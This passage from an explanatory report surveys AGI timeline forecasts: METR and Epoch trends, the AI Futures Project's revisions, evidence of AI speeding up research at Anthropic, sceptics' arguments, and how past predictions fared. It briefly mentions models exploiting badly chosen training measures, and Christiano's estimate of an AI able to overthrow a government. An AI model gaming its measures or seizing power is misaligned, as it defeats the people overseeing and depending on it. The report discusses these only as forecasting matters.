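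Sarma and colleagues report that compute-centric models now give central estimates in the 2030s. Because these models increasingly influence investment, the researchers also call for independent teams to challenge the models' assumptions, as happens with climate models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measured trend comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from different benchmarks. The index estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is on a common scale, so a new model's score can be compared with GPT-4's even if nobody ran the two on the same tests.

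The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the growth rate almost doubled around April 2024. Since then it has been fairly steady at 14 to 15 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 points a year.

The index depends less on one set of tasks than METR's horizon does, so forecasters can use it to help check whether a jump on METR's chart is real. But no score means "AGI", and a 15-point difference has no obvious meaning for the work a system can do. To get a date from the index, a forecaster must also assume how a score relates to something outside it.

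### How the AI Futures Project's model works

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His group's forecasting model combines measured trends with a feedback loop like Davidson's. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

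The model simulates how effective compute grows as companies add chips and researchers and as AI speeds up their work. Users set parameters such as AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running. The hardest parameter to set is the level of effective compute at which the automated coder arrives. Until 2026 the group estimated it from METR's horizons, by guessing which horizon such a coder would need and how the trend would change before reaching it.

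The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that this method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about how much growth would accelerate. The group therefore added two ways to estimate the level, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

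The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the first number, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR study of developers, as a rough lower bound, and starting from it gives spring 2030.

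He based the doubling time partly on surveys at Anthropic in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first number came from heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second from a different survey, so the two figures may not be comparable. By October 2026, employees were reporting an average of about 12. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered those answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal polls and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company equally.

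For the revenue method, the group links the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its ECI score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder. They expect revenue growth to slow, so they reduce the rate before extrapolating.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He says he chose the parameters without working out what dates they would produce. But the forecasters concede that they may have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views, and Lifland looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his own parameters. The methods also share a simulation of effective compute, so an error in it would affect all three.

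The forecasters who run the model adjust its output. Eli Lifland lengthens its timelines to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. An earlier version gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar than an automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, which he now thinks was the better forecast. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

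### From AI 2027 to November 2026

The group's best-known publication, *AI 2027* (April 2025), is a detailed story in which AI automates coding in 2027 and then AI research. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to about 2028, and Lifland's was later still.

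| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 in the story | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the dates moved later, mainly because the new model used a lower estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research. News reports in January 2026 said the group had delayed its prediction to 2034, but that was a date for superintelligence. The new forecast for autonomous coding was the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relayed an article in *The Guardian*.

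The 2034 date also seems to have been closer to Lifland's view than to Kokotajlo's, although it was attributed to Kokotajlo in headlines. The model's website then opened with Lifland's parameters, and an automated coder in early 2032 followed by superintelligence two years later fits Lifland's forecast much better than Kokotajlo's late 2029. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of "substantial errors" in the coverage. They made Kokotajlo's parameters the default to reduce the confusion. Comparing 2034 with the story's 2027 therefore mixes different people's forecasts, and often different milestones, which makes the change look much larger than it was.

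Three months later the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The first reason the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists is the switch to Time Horizon 1.1, which has a much shorter doubling time, so part of the revision came from better measurement of existing models.

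In August the AI Futures Project barely changed its medians, but it resolved an inconsistency in how they were defined. Its documents had implied that the dates allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, while some of the forecasters had assumed no such delays. The group now gives every date on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. An unconditional forecast would be later, but the group doesn't try to estimate by how much.

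According to the title of the November update, listed by the AI Futures Project (2026), the intelligence explosion will apparently happen "in 2027 after all". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all thought that a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research entirely, would probably arrive that year. Lifland brought his median forward by about three years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes them as also giving probabilities between 35% and 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. TED-AI, Greenblatt's top-expert standard, is the closest of these milestones to AGI.

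Their biggest reason was a report that METR had published five days earlier, after its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the company's overall pace had doubled, that guess would mean that without AI's contribution the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level.

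This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it can't support a precise date. METR's overall estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae notes that the index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. It also notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

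The result surprised close observers. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Including the unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that Mythos produced a single jump and left the underlying pace unchanged, as one still could from the released models alone. thezvi agrees with the direction of the AI Futures revision but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

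### Benchmarks and real work

The most serious objection to all these projections is that test tasks differ from jobs. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most real work lacks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. The researchers also tested models on real issues from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict.

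A constant gap like this would delay the projected dates without changing the trend. If the horizon for an experienced insider is 5 to 18 times shorter than METR's, reaching any given threshold takes another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about nine to seventeen months if each doubling takes four months. A widening gap would be a much bigger problem, because the projection's error would grow every year.

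In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap between METR's chart and AI's performance in actual work is widening. Using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, he finds much shorter time horizons than those on the chart. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart or *AI 2027* would imply. He has little or no comparable data from Anthropic, and a few months at one company is a short period for judging a trend.

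Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap isn't growing rapidly. On software tasks that are easy to check, the horizon seemed to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, while the author had expected it to be four times longer. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks might then manage two months of easily checked software work but less than a day of ordinary company work. Which of the three horizons matters for AGI depends on how much valuable work is easy to check, which none of the trend lines measures.

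The shortage of long tasks makes the newest measurements unreliable, even by METR's own estimates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model, with a range extending above 20 hours. A single measurement that uncertain can't show which of the competing doubling times is right.

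Fifty per cent reliability is also too low for most jobs. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar speeds, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability, so requiring more would mainly postpone the projected date. Opus 4.5 fits this pattern less well, because its 50% horizon was almost eleven times as long as its 80% horizon of 27 minutes, while earlier ratios were between four and six. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its present tasks, because it would need many more, most of them very short.

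Finally, growth may slow, as *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts for 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. That expansion can't continue, it argues, once it uses a sizeable share of all training compute. If the horizon doubles every four months until it reaches about one working month, then returns to the old doubling time of 207 days, it would reach the one-year bar in spring 2029 instead of mid-2028.

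METR answers that an exponential curve fitted its original data much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It avoids fitting a curve that levels off because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. That is a sound reason not to estimate the ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none. In its November report, METR also found no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

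## Arguments over whether current methods lead to AGI

Anyone who extends a trend to AGI assumes that the methods behind the trend will keep working until then. People who expect AGI within a few years mostly accept this, or think that AI will soon help find better methods. People who expect it later doubt one or both of these claims. Some also expect companies to adopt AI slowly, or governments to hold it back.

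### The case for present methods

Current systems come from scaling, reinforcement learning and work on agents. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships that predict how much a model will improve with more training compute. Companies have invested heavily because of these laws, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, and the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

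Reinforcement learning trains a model through practice. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares the simulated training environments to video games, in which the model tries an action, wins points for good outcomes and can repeat this billions of times. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way. Agents are models that can use tools, such as a code editor, and work through a long task step by step.

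These techniques work best where a computer can check the answer. A company can have a model write a huge number of maths problems, keep the ones with verified solutions and train the next model on them. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, thinks mathematics shows how fast models can improve this way. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him as saying that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that one has now solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. He means the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved. On this view, when a model lacks an ability, it is usually because nobody has yet built good training for it.

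### World models, reliability and learning on the job

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks no amount of training will get language models to human-level intelligence. He called them "not a viable path" in the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. In his view, an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets it predict the results of an action before taking it. Children build one by watching and handling objects, which text can only describe.

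If LeCun is right mainly about the physical world, the limits he describes would delay HLMI, which includes physical work, much more than TED-AI and several other milestones that exclude it. Developers also train models on images and video, so "language model" no longer describes everything they build. A robot that could do unfamiliar chores in a house it had never been in would be good evidence against LeCun, unless it succeeded by using the kind of world model he recommends.

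Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that language models are unreliable because they lack common sense and can't check a claim against an understanding of the world. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in January 2025 Marcus pointed to their failures at basic fact-checking. He wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules.

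Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%. A modest fall in the error rate can therefore make much longer tasks possible, which may help explain why time horizons have grown so quickly. Agents also run conventional software, such as calculators and proof checkers, to catch their own errors. Marcus could fairly call that a hybrid system, in which case part of his disagreement with the companies is about what to call present methods.

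The lack of continual learning is a harder objection to answer. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. It can keep notes, but it doesn't become more skilled through months of work as an employee does. This is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Models also need far more examples than people do, and Transformer's article suggests fixing this will probably take new methods.

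Some people with very short timelines accept this objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the host expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that models are less productive because they can't learn in basic ways. He says GPT-6 can solve famous maths problems but can't be his video editor. He expects AI to become good enough at AI research to help remove such weaknesses, so in his view current methods don't have to produce AGI directly.

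Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that rising costs would stall progress by 2027. By his figures, Nvidia's Hopper chips tripled the previous generation's performance for 1.7 times the power, a gain of about 76% per unit of power. The next generation, Blackwell, multiplied performance by 2.5 for the same increase in power, a gain of about 47%, and used twice the chip area. Companies have so far made up for the smaller gains by buying more chips, and the Epoch index showed no slowdown up to September 2026. But spending can't grow this fast forever, so Dettmers may be right that costs will stall progress but wrong about when.

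### The AAAI survey and the ARC tests

In a March 2025 survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents shared these doubts, saying it was unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

This is an opinion about the methods of the time, and it is weak evidence of when respondents expect AGI. A respondent could consider those methods inadequate but still forecast AGI in the 2030s, expecting somebody to find better ones within a decade. The question also leaves unclear what counts as scaling. Companies had only recently begun using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and respondents may or may not have included that.

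One of the main doubts about current methods is that language models recombine what they have seen and fail on problems that are truly new to them. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, holds this view, and said in 2024 that the industry's focus on these models had delayed AGI by five to ten years. He designed the ARC-AGI test to check for this weakness. Each puzzle in the original version, from 2019, shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

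The original ARC-AGI test remained difficult for AI models for years, but by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on it. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, came out in the same month as the AAAI survey. Leading models initially scored in the low single digits on it, but Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive environments that come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best AI model scored 0.5% at launch. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

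On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% in a different set-up. Both results depend on a "harness", the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its choices. The foundation compares models using its Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

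The gap seems to have a lot to do with memory. A player that forgets what it has already tried will struggle in a game without instructions, however well it reasons. Someone who expects AGI soon can argue that Astra already had the reasoning ability and only needed better record-keeping, which engineers can supply. A sceptic can reply that people bring their own memory to a new problem, and that a general system should too. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

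Even the lower score weakens the claim that these models can't handle novelty, because it rose from 0.5% in about six months. But the history of the series also supports the sceptics, since models that had done well on one version scored very low on the next when it came out. If models score highly on a new test the day it is released, with a neutral harness, sceptics should be persuaded that the models have a general ability to solve new problems. If scores start near zero again, people with short timelines should suspect that developers are solving one kind of problem at a time.

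The most useful evidence about continual learning would come from a workplace. If an AI took over a job like video editing and improved over several months without retraining, that would remove one of the best reasons to expect AGI to arrive late. If several more generations of models still couldn't do this, it would be hard to argue that the problem is minor.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

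AI already takes part in its own development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers used early chatbots to write short pieces of code that they copied into their files, and later used agents that could edit whole files. Better models help researchers find better algorithms and training data, which they use to build still better models. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow within a year or two from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

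People call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about the term's meaning. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or no longer depends on people. Sam Altman's remark that the industry had reached a "larval version" of self-improvement is easy to defend in the first sense but much harder in the others.

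Whether the feedback compounds depends on two opposing effects. Suppose that doubling AI's ability makes research f times faster, but that the next doubling needs d times as much research because people have already made the easy discoveries. Then:

next doubling time = last doubling time × d/f

Suppose each doubling speeds up research by a factor of f, while the next doubling takes d times as much work. If f is 2 and d is 1.5, successive doublings take 12 months, 9 months and just under 7 months. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although physical limits would end the process long before that. If f is 1.5 and d is 2, the doublings take 12, 16 and 21 months, so progress slows down even though AI makes the research faster at every step.

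Several bottlenecks could reduce f. Researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to train models, and they need suitable data. AI might also become good at narrow parts of research without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and Whitfill list these possibilities but don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Coding shows how one slow step can limit the whole process. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, argues that faster coding need not speed up research by nearly as much. If coding takes up a fraction c of a researcher's time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole job gets faster by:

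1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

If researchers spend half their time coding and coding becomes 12 times faster, their work overall becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding were instant, their work would be only twice as fast. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and researchers can partly avoid the limit by choosing projects that need more code and less of everything else.

Diminishing returns would raise d. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the lower branches. Its early success is weak evidence of how it will do higher up. METR tested something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work. The Decoder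 reports that six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from one of the latest records and made only small contributions.

Patel replies that AI research is unusually easy to automate because computers can check many of its results. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Good ideas also prove useful beyond their original purpose. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and companies first taught models to reason using school maths and simple programming problems.

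The researcher Cindy Wu objects that choosing a good measure is most of the work. A bad one rewards models for exploiting it, and somebody has to build the data and environments that make a measure meaningful. Patel answers with a study, which he helped fund, of public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers do that work themselves, so an AI that replaced them could do it too. But the study covers the first stage of training and provides less evidence about the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning, where Wu's objection applies most directly.

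### What the measurements show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a main figure of a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own index, but this depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

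Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not see the confidential version of its report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already passed an early-warning threshold.

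A doubled pace of research could be a one-time gain from AI, like the gain from a better laboratory instrument, or it could be part of feedback that compounds. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The measurements aren't yet enough to distinguish these cases, because they cover only about a year of faster growth, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the first part of that growth.

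Economists who have modelled the feedback are more cautious. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists concluded that it was not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They know least about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and they call their numerical estimates very loose. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated such a model and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to a summary on Noahpinion.

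Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI data in which AI could automate only short pieces of research, and partly on the lack of visible acceleration. The second argument is weaker now, because METR published evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic two months after his essay appeared in September 2026. His estimate of diminishing returns doesn't depend on that argument.

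These findings can all be correct, because AI can double the pace of research while the feedback remains too weak to keep increasing it. Cunningham and Whitfill worked on both METR's Anthropic assessment and the economic paper. However, the sceptical estimates are about the present, and the feedback should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. According to METR's report, people at Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant.

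The next year or so should therefore be informative. If AI does a growing share of the research but Anthropic's progress stays at about twice the old pace, diminishing returns are probably cancelling out the extra help, and forecasters who expect an explosion should move their dates later. If the pace doubles again, and the scores of other companies' models also show it, the estimates by Naam and the economists will look too low. Sarma and colleagues would revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research, or could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

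### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo discussed these questions with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they disagreed mainly over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years.

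Erdil said the difference came down mainly to belief in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI learns to use a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed outside data so much more efficiently that about ten years of progress takes six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

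Thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by extending Anthropic's internal figures, which suggested that Claude could be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027. Their agreement adds little to Kokotajlo's case because both estimates rely on the recent trend at one company.

The two men's views are closer together than their headline numbers. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he also sees a substantial chance that it will come very early. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men think society needs a plan whether full automation comes early or late.

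New evidence could change both Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates without bringing them closer. Suppose they both see something that is three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Kokotajlo's estimate would rise from 50% to 75%, and Erdil's from 20% to 43%. They would agree only after much stronger evidence, or if they agreed in advance about what each result would mean.

### From capability to economic change

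Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is important but expect it to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each stage can only happen so fast. Product developers have to find out what goes wrong in real use, and organisations have to change their rules, training and habits.

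Medicine shows why this can take so long. Hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of cases. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly detected what the staff already suspected. Nobody could have discovered that from a high test score alone, so hospitals have good reason to be slow to adopt the next such system.

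Narayanan debated Kokotajlo in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (June 2025). One of the main issues was the difference between capability and power. An AI can be extremely good at solving problems without having the money, legal authority or trust it needs to act on the solutions. According to the Limitless Podcast's summary, Narayanan believes that people can control AI and that it will reshape society slowly.

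Sales growth is the best reply so far to doubts about current methods. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In the first part of 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of eight times. Such a fast increase in spending suggests that customers find the products useful.

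Some of this increase occurs because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, makes up a larger share of the total each year. OpenAI's revenue has grown three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. If two companies with revenues of 80 and 20 grow 3.5 times and 10 times a year, their combined revenue rises from 100 to 480 in the first year, which is 4.8 times, and to 2,980 in the second, which is 6.2 times. Total growth speeds up even though each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace as it becomes most of the market.

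Revenue also shows only that customers are buying AI, not that they have reorganised their work around it. Programming was the easiest field for AI to enter because the work is digital and a computer can test the result. If the same growth appeared in medicine or law, with AI making decisions that staff no longer checked, Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale would look too long. If revenue growth slowed while models kept improving, that would be good evidence for their view.

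Slow adoption doesn't have to delay AGI, because the companies that build AI are also its keenest users and don't have to wait for slower adopters such as hospitals. But they pay for computing power partly with revenue and partly with money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. If customers lose interest, the next models will come later too.

### Deliberate slowdown

Most of the forecasts in this debate, including Kokotajlo's, assume that nobody will deliberately stop the work. *We could be 12 months away from AIs* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano sees a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if development doesn't slow down. That estimate would no longer apply if companies paused work on better algorithms, as he wants them to do until they can protect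 their models and research secrets from theft.

Kokotajlo's group has also described its preferred alternative. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which 80,000 Hours covers in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China reach a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. This is a proposal, so it doesn't contradict his forecast for 2027, and the thirteen-year difference comes almost entirely from a political decision.

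Support for slowing AI development grew in 2026, but there was no agreement to do so. In September, Dario Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. China rejected the call, according to the headline of a Rest of World report listed in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Later that month, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in Congress a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is listed in the references of The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

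AI companies still have an incentive to move fast, because one that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his appeal, and it completed training runs for more unreleased models in the weeks around it. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

A pause of a few weeks at one company would hardly change a forecast for 2028, let alone one for the 2030s. A lasting agreement could add years, but only if it covered the activity driving progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so a limit on new chips might leave much of the research feedback in place.

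Forecasters would have a strong reason to move their dates later if the United States and China signed rules with inspections in both countries, or if a leading company kept its research models idle for many months while a competitor caught up. They have little reason to add a delay if companies endorse a slower pace but keep training larger models and giving AI more of the research.

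## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast that puts AGI in 2030 or 2050, but the dates in many older predictions have passed. Forecasters have also predicted smaller steps, such as test scores and company revenue, that we can now compare with the actual results.

### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

People often say that forecasters always put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of these 95 dates, 34 (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, compared with about 13% if the dates had been spread evenly over 75 years. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and the time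 between prediction and predicted date looked much the same for them as for the rest.

A date about twenty years ahead is convenient for the person who gives it, because it is close enough to make their work seem relevant, but a failure won't become obvious until late in their career or after it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival idea, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data don't support this idea.

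In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970, he had moved the date to about 1994, 24 years away. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many old predictions in context for Open Philanthropy, concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. The most famous example is a 1970 magazine article that quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains many other errors.

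The 67 computer scientists Donald Michie polled in 1972 were also less optimistic than the quotations suggest. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group expected them after 2022 and may still be right.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same name, and Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

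| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists strongly prefer dates about twenty years ahead. Other AI researchers show a much weaker preference, and the remaining group shows none.

Even this rests on very little data. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version without duplicates and survey results has only 65 predictions. Those from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, as the belief implies, but most were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for that number to change. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% come from three small groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people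 whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a prediction in public also seem to give dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answer a survey. The pattern may therefore reflect the views of a few enthusiasts more than those of AI researchers.

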